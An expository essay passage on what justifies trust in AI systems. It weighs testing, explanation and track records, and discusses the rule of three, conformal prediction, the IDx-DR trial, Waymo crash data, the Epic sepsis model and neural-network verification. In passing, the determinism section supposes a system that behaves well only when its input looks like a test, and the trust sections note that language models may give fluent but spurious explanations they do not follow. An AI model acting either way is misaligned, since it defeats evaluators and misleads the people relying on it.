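People can also write a clear contract and later find out it was the wrong one. For example, the hiker's tool would have scored highly for picking the shorter path.

### The system as a deterministic tool

Shen treats an AI system as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. Many systems use random numbers, but he counts these as part of the input. This assumption makes testing more informative than it would be with a person. An auditor can repeat a test on a lender's software as often as she likes, and the results can't be affected by fatigue or a wish to impress her, as a person's could.

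The assumption holds for the X-ray software as long as nobody updates it. It is less useful for a system whose input is never the same twice. An AI agent that handles someone's email responds to the whole conversation and to whatever other people write back. It may be deterministic in Shen's sense, but nobody can rerun the same situation to see what it does. He concedes something similar when he says that a model becomes less deterministic for users who can't control its input.

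Determinism also doesn't ensure that a system will behave similarly on new inputs and old ones. A deterministic system could always behave well when the input looks like a test and badly otherwise.

Treating the system as a tool also sets aside whether the people who use it can be trusted. Shen separates trust in a system from trust in whoever deploys it, and focuses on the first. He compares AI to nuclear weapons. One country may trust that the weapons work as advertised without trusting how another country will use them. Similarly, a loan applicant may know that the lender's model is accurate and still doubt that the lender uses it in her interest.

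She probably can't run the model at will either, so the argument that behaviour is enough doesn't apply to her directly. Shen proposes that developers prepare certificates that people can understand, as lawyers present evidence to a jury. But a jury usually hears from two sides, and a developer who selects all the certificates has an obvious reason to leave out any that are unfavourable.

### What seeing inside can add

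In Shen's framework, understanding contributes to trust by producing certificates. He accepts that these can be better in some ways than certificates from testing alone.

Testers can need much less data when they know which flaw to look for. For example, one classifier relied on spoons to identify chocolate sauce in pictures. If one picture in 1,000 shows a spoon without sauce, a tester who draws pictures at random would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such picture. A tester who knows about the flaw can simply photograph a spoon without sauce.

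Understanding can also help when the contract is vague. A person may see how a model treats applicants and recognise that it is unfair before she can say which definition of fairness it violates. Shen is wary of this because he thinks developers should define the contract first and then build a model that meets it. His advice makes sense for a new product, but it is less helpful to people who already have to live with a system and discover what they object to only when they see how it works.

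Inspecting a model's internals is especially good at revealing failure. If it shows that the model reasons wrongly about something, that is a strong reason not to trust the model on any input where that thing matters. Findings that a model has learned the right things are much weaker evidence that it can be trusted. Even dozens of them would not show that it will fulfil its contract, because something else in the model could still cause errors. Shen therefore gives inspection an important role in lowering trust that is too high, but he wants to see the system run before anyone trusts it more.

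## Does a good track record justify relying on something nobody understands?

Shen treats a system's past behaviour as evidence of how it will handle the next case, but a critic can ask why that behaviour should count as evidence if nobody knows what produced it. Philosophers have discussed this question mostly in relation to medicine, because doctors relied on things they didn't understand long before AI.

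### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and nobody is certain why it helps. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London observes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to predict and undervalue statistical methods. He argues that medicine should require proof that AI works, as it does for drugs.

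London grants that explanation is a mark of expertise in some fields. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will bear its load because they know almost all the causes involved. Medical theories are much less dependable. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though most began with a plausible account of why they should work. For decades, surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, a careful test is a better guide than a good explanation, and that insisting on a simpler but less accurate model means accepting avoidable deaths.

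He doesn't think every track record is good enough. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which developers have validated it. He also wants it tested against standard care in trials before hospitals adopt it, and audited afterwards.

The hardest case for this view is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the ratings to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, which its data could support, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer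 a different question.

He is right about the network, but the case still shows a weakness of track records. A test on past patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received intensive care too. A trial of the ratings in use could have revealed it, at some risk to the patients involved. A doctor reading the simpler model might have noticed it before any such trial.

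London also compares systems by their accuracy rather than by what happens to patients. A doctor may ignore a correct warning if she can't see the reason for it, so a less accurate system that she understands could in principle save more lives. The objection is fair, but the experiments on explanations show little sign of a benefit that large.

### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends track records more generally, starting with computer simulations. These run through far more steps than a person could check in a lifetime. If a scientist had to check every step before she could justifiably believe a result, she could justifiably believe hardly any simulation results.

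Durán and Formanek get round this with a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. He gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck and gives no reason to expect another. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, says that a person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable computer simulation.

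Everything then depends on how anyone can tell that a simulation is reliable. They list four sources of evidence.

| Source | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and comparing its results with measurements |
| Robustness analysis | Building models with different structures and seeing which results they share |
| A history of successes and failures | Learning from how the same techniques have worked in earlier projects |
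| Expert knowledge | Having specialists judge the assumptions and say whether the results are plausible |

Robustness analysis is the least familiar of these. Ajelli and colleagues built two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of whole populations linked by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, but their predictions of how many people would catch it differed by 5–10%. The agreement makes the timing more credible, because two such different models are unlikely to produce similar dates by chance.

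Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but they offer no way to measure how much each source adds. They note that climate science has to rely more on experts because validation data are scarce.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, applied the theory to medical AI. They acknowledge that it applies imperfectly. Verification compares a program with the equations it is supposed to solve, but a network trained on scans has no equations of disease to be compared with. Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, list the newer indicators of reliability as a system's technical robustness, its fit with computer-based scientific practice, and the social process by which scientists come to accept a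 result.

This view is broader than Shen's because it counts evidence from people who understand the science, the program or the methods behind a system, as well as evidence from running it. It is therefore seldom quite true that nobody understands the systems that computational reliabilism is used to defend.

### Establishing that a process is reliable

A coffee drinker can taste every cup, but a doctor who uses software to calculate a chemotherapy dose can't easily tell whether the dose was right. On Goldman's original theory, her belief that it was right is still justified if the software is in fact reliable, even if she has no evidence that it is.

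Durán and Formanek find this too lax and require reasons for thinking that the sources of evidence are themselves reliable. A simulation that starts from random positions, for example, can be no more reliable than its random-number generator. But those reasons may need further support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this ends. The same is true of any instrument, and in practice scientists stop asking for more support when independent checks agree. Somebody will still need to understand some of the steps in the justification, if only to judge whether a test measured the right thing.

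Durán and Jongsma answer that explanations have the same problem. A second program produces the heat map of a scan, and a doctor needs some reason to believe that program too. Researchers have found heat maps that don't faithfully show how the first program reached its result, which supports this argument. But the argument doesn't apply to a scorecard that a person can read directly, because it needs no second program to explain it.

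They are less consistent about whether transparency is needed at all. They call more transparency "not always necessary" in one place and "necessary, although not sufficient" in another, as Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. Ferrario and Loi think the first claim fits the theory better, and this seems right. If outside evidence can establish that a system is reliable, seeing inside it provides further evidence but isn't required.

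### From a success rate to one patient

Suppose software diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients correctly. Fifty of the 1,000 have a rare blood disorder, and the software diagnoses only ten of them correctly. A patient with the disorder therefore has a 20% chance of a correct diagnosis, not 95%. A doctor who knows that the disorder affects the software's accuracy can look up the right figure. But if nobody has thought to count those patients separately, the doctor will quote 95% in good faith.

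London replies that ordinary medicine has the same problem. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, and doctors adjust for age or other illnesses using judgement that nobody has validated and that they may be unable to explain. This answers the charge that AI is uniquely at fault, but it doesn't help the patient. A doctor who knows something about her that isn't in the software's data has a reason to hesitate.

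Even a correct prediction about a patient doesn't settle how to treat them. Durán and Jongsma describe software that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors both believe the software and want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief without justifying what she does next.

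### Is AI held to a higher standard than people?

Nobody can inspect the brain of a doctor or a judge, so Zerilli and colleagues (2019) asked whether critics of black-box AI apply a double standard. They rejected the assumptions that AI should have to be more transparent than people ordinarily are and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. We usually accept the reasons people give afterwards, without demanding an account of what went on in their heads. London adds that several explanations often fit the same decision, so hearing one may not reveal why the person made it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, goes further and calls people fundamentally opaque, yet we still trust them.

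People can be questioned about their decisions and held responsible for them. If a loan officer says she refused an applicant because of two missed payments, a colleague can ask why she approved someone else with three. Her reason is useful even if it doesn't accurately describe what happened in her brain, because it gives others a rule to hold her to. A language model will also give reasons when asked, but nothing ensures that it will follow them in the next case.

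Software can match part of this advantage, because an auditor can run both applicants through the lender's program and compare the results. Responsibility is harder to replace, since there is no point in disciplining software. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for how they use machines they don't fully understand, such as MRI scanners. Holding doctors responsible seems fair when they know roughly when the machine fails and are free to disregard it, but much less fair when their hospital expects them to follow it.

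Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that the philosophy of science has a similar gap. Some accounts of complicated instruments, including Durán and Formanek's, deal with opacity, and others deal with agency when people depend on machines for knowledge, but none deals with both.

Some of the double standard is justified. One loan officer's odd habits affect the people who come to her desk, but a flaw in a widely used model affects every applicant of every lender that uses it. That alone is a good reason to ask more of the model, though perhaps we should ask for more testing rather than more explanation. People may also be owed reasons so that they can contest a decision, however accurate the system is.

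### Trust in the moral sense

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. To explain why, Durán and Pozzi contrast the disappointment of a lamp failing with the betrayal of a friend revealing a secret. On the usual philosophical view, trust combines reliance, which is the expectation that the other party will perform, with an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. Reliance is close to what engineers mean by trust. If software can have neither goodwill nor commitment, then no track record, however good, could justify trusting it in the philosophical sense.

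Durán and Pozzi sort the replies into several groups. Some philosophers credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Nickel holds that people trust a system when they give it discretion, and that its designers bear the moral expectations that come with this. Sutrop holds that people are really trusting the designers and developers. Others define trust without any moral content.

This matters little to a doctor deciding whether to accept a dose, because she needs to know whether the software will be right. It matters more to a patient who wants somebody to care what happens to her. She has to look for that in a person or an organisation, and she can misjudge them too. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients probably did trust her in the full moral sense, but to be protected they needed someone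 to check her degree.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Ferrario and Loi use one of the definitions of trust that have no moral content. They say that to trust something is to rely on it with little or no monitoring. A radiologist who rereads every scan after the software has read it doesn't trust the software much, even if she always agrees with it.

Under this definition, an explanation fosters trust only if it justifies a belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief causes the person to monitor the system less. A soothing explanation that contains no evidence doesn't meet the first condition, and an explanation that convinces the radiologist doesn't meet the second if she still rereads every scan.

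Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations don't contribute to the user's own trust in this sense. A plausible reason is that reading an explanation of each output is itself a form of monitoring. A radiologist can better justify checking the software less by comparing its readings with her own for a while and finding them reliable.

They do think explanations could support everybody else's trust. A patient depends on the software and the radiologist together. If explanations help the radiologist catch the software's mistakes, the pair becomes more reliable, and the patient has more reason to accept the result without a second opinion. She can trust the pair partly because the radiologist doesn't fully trust the software. But this works only if explanations help users catch mistakes, and in most experiments they have done so only slightly or not at all.

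A good track record justifies less checking, but without checks the record stops growing. If the radiologist no longer rereads any scans, she won't find out when a new scanner makes the software worse. Some monitoring has to continue for the justification to last, so complete trust in this sense, with no checking at all, would remove its own justification.

### Why explanation can fail between ideal parties

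*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that an explanation may not be available, even when both sides are honest, rational and eager to succeed. Everyone cited so far has assumed that it is.

In the model, explaining something means connecting it to a concept that the listener already has. An engineer might explain software that combines many decision trees by comparing it to a doctor seeking several opinions. But she may not think of this and start with the mathematics instead. The explainer doesn't know which concepts the two of them share, so she tries one after another. If she has N concepts, including the one she wants to explain, and shares K of the others with the listener, the average number of attempts she needs is

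N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts and 29 shared, she needs 10 attempts on average. With only two shared, she needs 100.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than she hoped. Suppose she starts by considering every amount of overlap equally likely. Her first attempt then has a one-in-two chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to one in three, after two it falls to one in four, and so on. If success is worth £100 and each attempt costs £15, the sixth attempt has an expected value of about £14, so she should give up after five failures. With 29 shared concepts among her 300, she will give up about 60% of the time, even though an explanation exists and nobody has done anything wrong.

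Truong and colleagues infer that the more an AI system knows, the harder it will be for it to explain itself, but this follows only if the amount of knowledge it shares with its users stays the same. With 3,000 concepts and 299 shared, the average is again 10 attempts, and a system trained on human writing may well share more with its users as it learns more. The model also assumes that the explainer picks concepts blindly, whereas a good teacher asks what the listener knows, so "inevitable" is too strong. The model does show that a failed explanation needn't be a sign of bad faith or a bad system.

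A user who can't get an explanation can still refuse the output, so the result doesn't show that she ought to trust it. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute for understanding, because someone who accepts a conclusion without understanding it can't adapt it or pass it on properly. They also worry that language models will win trust with fluent but spurious explanations, and that people will then stop asking for real ones. They recommend building verifiable track records in particular fields, as calculators have done, and suspect that this will be easier for specialised systems than for general ones.

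### People as handlers

Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers rather than users, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler can't see into her dog's mind, but she trusts it because she is familiar with it. She has watched it learn, knows what confuses it and can often sense that something is wrong before she can say what.

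Future handlers should therefore be present while developers train the system, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it themselves. They should keep working with it after each deployment, when technicians investigate what went wrong. In the field, the handler decides whether it is safe to let the system act and is responsible for what it does, just as a dog's handler is responsible for the dog when she takes off its muzzle.

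Wood acknowledges that the comparison between dogs and software has limits. A mistake in networked software can spread to every machine that runs it, whereas a dog's mistake stays with that dog. Software goes wrong because of bad data or enemy interference, rather than fear or frenzy. People can also become too attached to a machine. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot that was meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

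The proposal supplements a success rate with a person who has learned when this particular system fails. But Wood offers no experiment showing that people can develop a dependable feel for software. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and can tell a lot from a dog's posture, whereas a neural network gives no such signs and an update can change its behaviour overnight. Quick feedback helped the trivia players judge their AI teammates, but if a system rarely fails, or its failures come to light months later, a handler could become very familiar with it and still not know when to stop it.

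## How much can testing guarantee?

If a system seldom fails, even a long test may contain no failures. Testers can still calculate how high its failure rate might be. A few thousand cases are enough to put a useful limit on the rate of common errors, but doing the same for very rare disasters would require a longer test than anyone could run.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of cases, and each test case is an independent draw from the cases it will meet in use. The chance of getting through one case without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n cases is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one that solves

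(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons, citing a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations of a new kind without a death can conclude only that the death rate is probably below 10%. The approximation is good for larger tests. To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, the rule requires 3,000 trials without a failure, and the exact number is 2,995, according to the documentation of the `reliability` software library.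 If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 4,700 trials.

The trials must be independent. Ten scans from each of 100 patients don't count as 1,000 trials, because if a patient's anatomy causes the software to make an error on one scan, it may do so on all ten. A fault that appears only on inputs nobody sampled would not change the calculation.

Engineers sometimes require safety-critical software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, to fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take about 340 years, and strictly speaking the count would restart whenever someone changed the software.

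Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from this kind of calculation that no statistical method could establish such reliability. They found that models that extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs still required far too much testing. They also considered running several separately written programs that do the same job, so that one can take over if another fails. This helps most if the programs fail independently. Two independent programs that each fail in one hour out of 1,000 will fail together in one hour out of a million. If they share a tenth of their failures, they will fail together in about one hour out of 10,000. AI systems can share failures too, as the trivia players found when both of their AI teammates gave the same wrong answer.

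Littlewood likewise found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Both papers are about conventional software, but the same arithmetic applies to neural networks. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input in a range, which testing a sample of those inputs cannot do.

### Conformal prediction

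Most AI systems make mistakes often enough for testers to measure, so a developer can aim for a known error rate rather than zero errors. Conformal prediction does this by letting a system give several answers when it is unsure. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as requiring no assumptions about the model and minimal assumptions about the data, so it works on a black box.

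Suppose software estimates the probability of each possible diagnosis from a scan. A hospital wants a short list of diagnoses that will include the right one 90% of the time. Its staff can produce the list as follows:

1. Collect 99 scans with known diagnoses that the developer did not use in training.
2. Score each scan as 1 minus the probability the software gave to the right diagnosis. If the software gave it 0.8, the score is 0.2. A high score means the software did badly.
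3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new scan, list every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the cut-off if that diagnosis were right. Here, that means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

| New scan | Fracture | Dislocation | No injury | Diagnoses listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Fracture |
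| Less clear | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 | Fracture, dislocation |
| Unclear | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | All three |

The 90% comes from counting. If the new scan is just like the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places from lowest to highest (ignoring ties). So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the right diagnosis is on the list.

This works for a bad model too, but the lists will be long. If the software merely guessed, it would have to list nearly every diagnosis for nearly every patient. The hospital therefore needs to know how long the lists usually are as well as how often they include the right answer.

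"Just like the old ones" means that the old and new cases must be exchangeable, so that shuffling them wouldn't change the probabilities. Distribution shift, for example from a new scanner, breaks this assumption. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) mentions versions for data that have shifted, but the hospital has to know or estimate how the cases have changed to use one.

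Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average. The true coverage (how often the lists include the right answer) depends partly on which 99 scans the hospital happened to collect. It typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points with 99 scans and by about 1 point with 999.

Coverage can also differ much more between groups of patients. Suppose the lists include the right diagnosis for 95% of adults, who make up 80% of patients, and for 70% of children, the other 20%. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, although the lists omit the right diagnosis six times as often for children. The hospital could fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for children, if it had enough of their scans. But the tutorial cites proofs that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage for every possible kind of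 case.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR is software that looks for the disease in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. It reports whether the patient has more than a mild case, and no doctor has to check the result.

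*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise the system. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. Staff at these sites who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the system after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took a more detailed set, which expert readers graded without seeing the system's results.

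The software's maker paid for the trial, which gave it an interest in the result. But an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the data were final. The researchers also set the measures of success in advance, with advice from the FDA.

The software detected more than mild disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of cases detected) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of unaffected people cleared) was 90.7%. Both figures were above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't establish that the true figure was above 85%. The formal test only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75%, which the trial did.

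These figures leave out 73 people who completed the procedures. The experts had not completed a grading for 40 of them. When the researchers assumed that the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, which still passed the formal test. The software had rejected the other 33 people's photographs as too poor to read, and ten of those people had the disease. If these ten are counted as missed, the software detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83%.

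An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test, which would have led people to expect 3 missed cases in 100 rather than 13. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the experts' better photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same pictures as the software, so neither could detect disease outside them. The clinic staff also took poorer pictures than specialists would have, and the patients were chosen less selectively.

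The software found all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. This is encouraging, but with so few cases it could still miss up to 17% of them. (The rule of three gives 19%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for the kind of patient in the trial, which was adults of 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The authorisation doesn't cover other eye diseases, and in the trial the software did not flag six of the 11 people with a possible sign of glaucoma. The trial tested the software, the camera and the staff together, so its result couldn't be assumed to apply when the developers paired an improved version of the software with a cheaper handheld camera that took one picture of each eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study they ran at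 eight sites.

### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues, compares crashes over the taxis' first 56.7 million miles with police records for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to the company's statement in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Human Progress reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

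Waymo now publishes figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. The table shows roughly how many crashes its percentages imply.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Comparing the two kinds of driver fairly is difficult. Operators of driverless cars have to report even small bumps, while people often don't report crashes. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes based on an estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company also measures its own mileage and chose the method of comparison, so outside checks are valuable.

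The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, carried out one such check. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles. For human drivers, Collision Repair Mag gives 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore about 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1. The preprint has not yet passed peer review, and its results depend on the researchers' judgement of each report. But at the human rate Waymo would have had about 200 such crashes, so a few dozen misjudged reports would not change the conclusion.

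The result varies by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, which is far too few for a useful comparison.

Other kinds of data support the overall finding. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) analyzes only the mix of crash types, so its results don't depend on mileage figures, including Waymo's. They fit the finding that driverless cars have especially few crashes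 at intersections, but they can't show how often the cars crash.

The evidence supports the claim that, on ordinary streets in these cities, Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Those drivers include drunk and tired people, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. It also provides little evidence about driving in snow, because these cities get hardly any, or about other companies' cars, because those companies don't publish their mileage. A low average crash rate doesn't rule out particular faults either, and CBT News notes that Waymo has had a series of recent recalls.

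Deaths are much harder to assess because they are rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive between about 210 and 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison have nearly four injury crashes per million miles, so less than a million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo's total mileage has only just reached the distance needed for deaths, and its main figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also advises against using a national average, because crash rates differ so much between places.

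The crash record can't have justified putting the first cars on the road, because it didn't exist then. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether each version of its software is ready, and later uses the record to check whether those decisions were sound.

### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

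*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the Epic Sepsis Model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, which was substantially worse than Epic had reported. Guessing would give 50%. As *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reported at the time, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

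Both sets of figures may have been right, because they measured different things. Epic had defined sepsis by hospital billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but billing codes alone are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. He and his colleagues also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins, which matters a great deal for a warning.

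The model also used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert that follows the prescription may be correct but add no new information. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the equivalent of the 63% figure ranged from 47%, which is worse than chance, to 83% in outside tests.

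In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital could adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it between 82% and 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version on the same visits. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 83% to 86%, so this time the outside results broadly agreed with the developer's.

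The new version still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Catching 60% required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases.

Even these results may somewhat overstate how well the system works. The researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order them. They also had to exclude some patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The study didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

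### Why the sepsis figure was no use to hospitals

Hospitals wanted to know whether Epic's model would warn doctors of sepsis before they recognised it themselves. Epic's original figure measured agreement with billing codes, and a model can agree well with those without giving an early warning. In the retinopathy trial, success meant agreeing with experts who had examined better pictures of the same eyes. The driverless-car studies counted crashes and injuries, which passengers and pedestrians want to avoid. The definitions in the trial and the car studies weren't perfect, but readers could learn something from the results about the outcomes they cared about.

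The retinopathy and driving results also came from the conditions in which people would use the systems, and the claims based on them covered little beyond those conditions. A clinic with the same camera and similar patients could reasonably expect the software to do about as well as it did in the trial. A hospital that bought the first sepsis model had no such basis for predicting how well it would work, as the wide range of later results shows.

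Outsiders could also check the claims about the retinopathy software and Waymo more easily than the claim about the sepsis model. An independent firm controlled the retinopathy software during its trial, and Waymo's crash reports are public. The sepsis model was already in hundreds of hospitals by the time Wong and colleagues published their test of it in 2021.

Complexity doesn't explain the difference. The original sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as a lender's scorecard does, while the retinopathy software relies largely on neural networks. Hospitals couldn't read the sepsis model because Epic kept it secret. If Epic had published it, a doctor who saw antibiotics among the inputs might have guessed that some warnings would come too late, but she would still have had to test the model to find out how many.

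A large hospital can do this fairly quickly by running the model in the background without showing anyone its alerts. In the 2026 study, Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, or about 100 every nine days. With 100 cases, a hospital could estimate the share the model catches to within about 10 percentage points. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test even the new version on their own patients. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

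## How much can mathematical proof guarantee?

Unlike a test, a proof can show that a system's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. Formal verification is the search for such proofs, and a program that does this for neural networks is called a verifier. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the set or properties that nobody stated.

### Proving a property of a small network

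Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs

max(0, a − b) + 0.5

The function max(0, x), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many neural networks contain thousands of ReLUs. If a can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and b anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, there are infinitely many combinations, but a verifier can carry these limits through the calculation one step at a time.

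| Step | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| a − b | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| max(0, a − b) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| max(0, a − b) + 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The output must lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so it never falls below 0.5. (In this case it wouldn't for any a and b, because a ReLU's output is never negative. The stronger limit of 0.6 does depend on the input ranges.)

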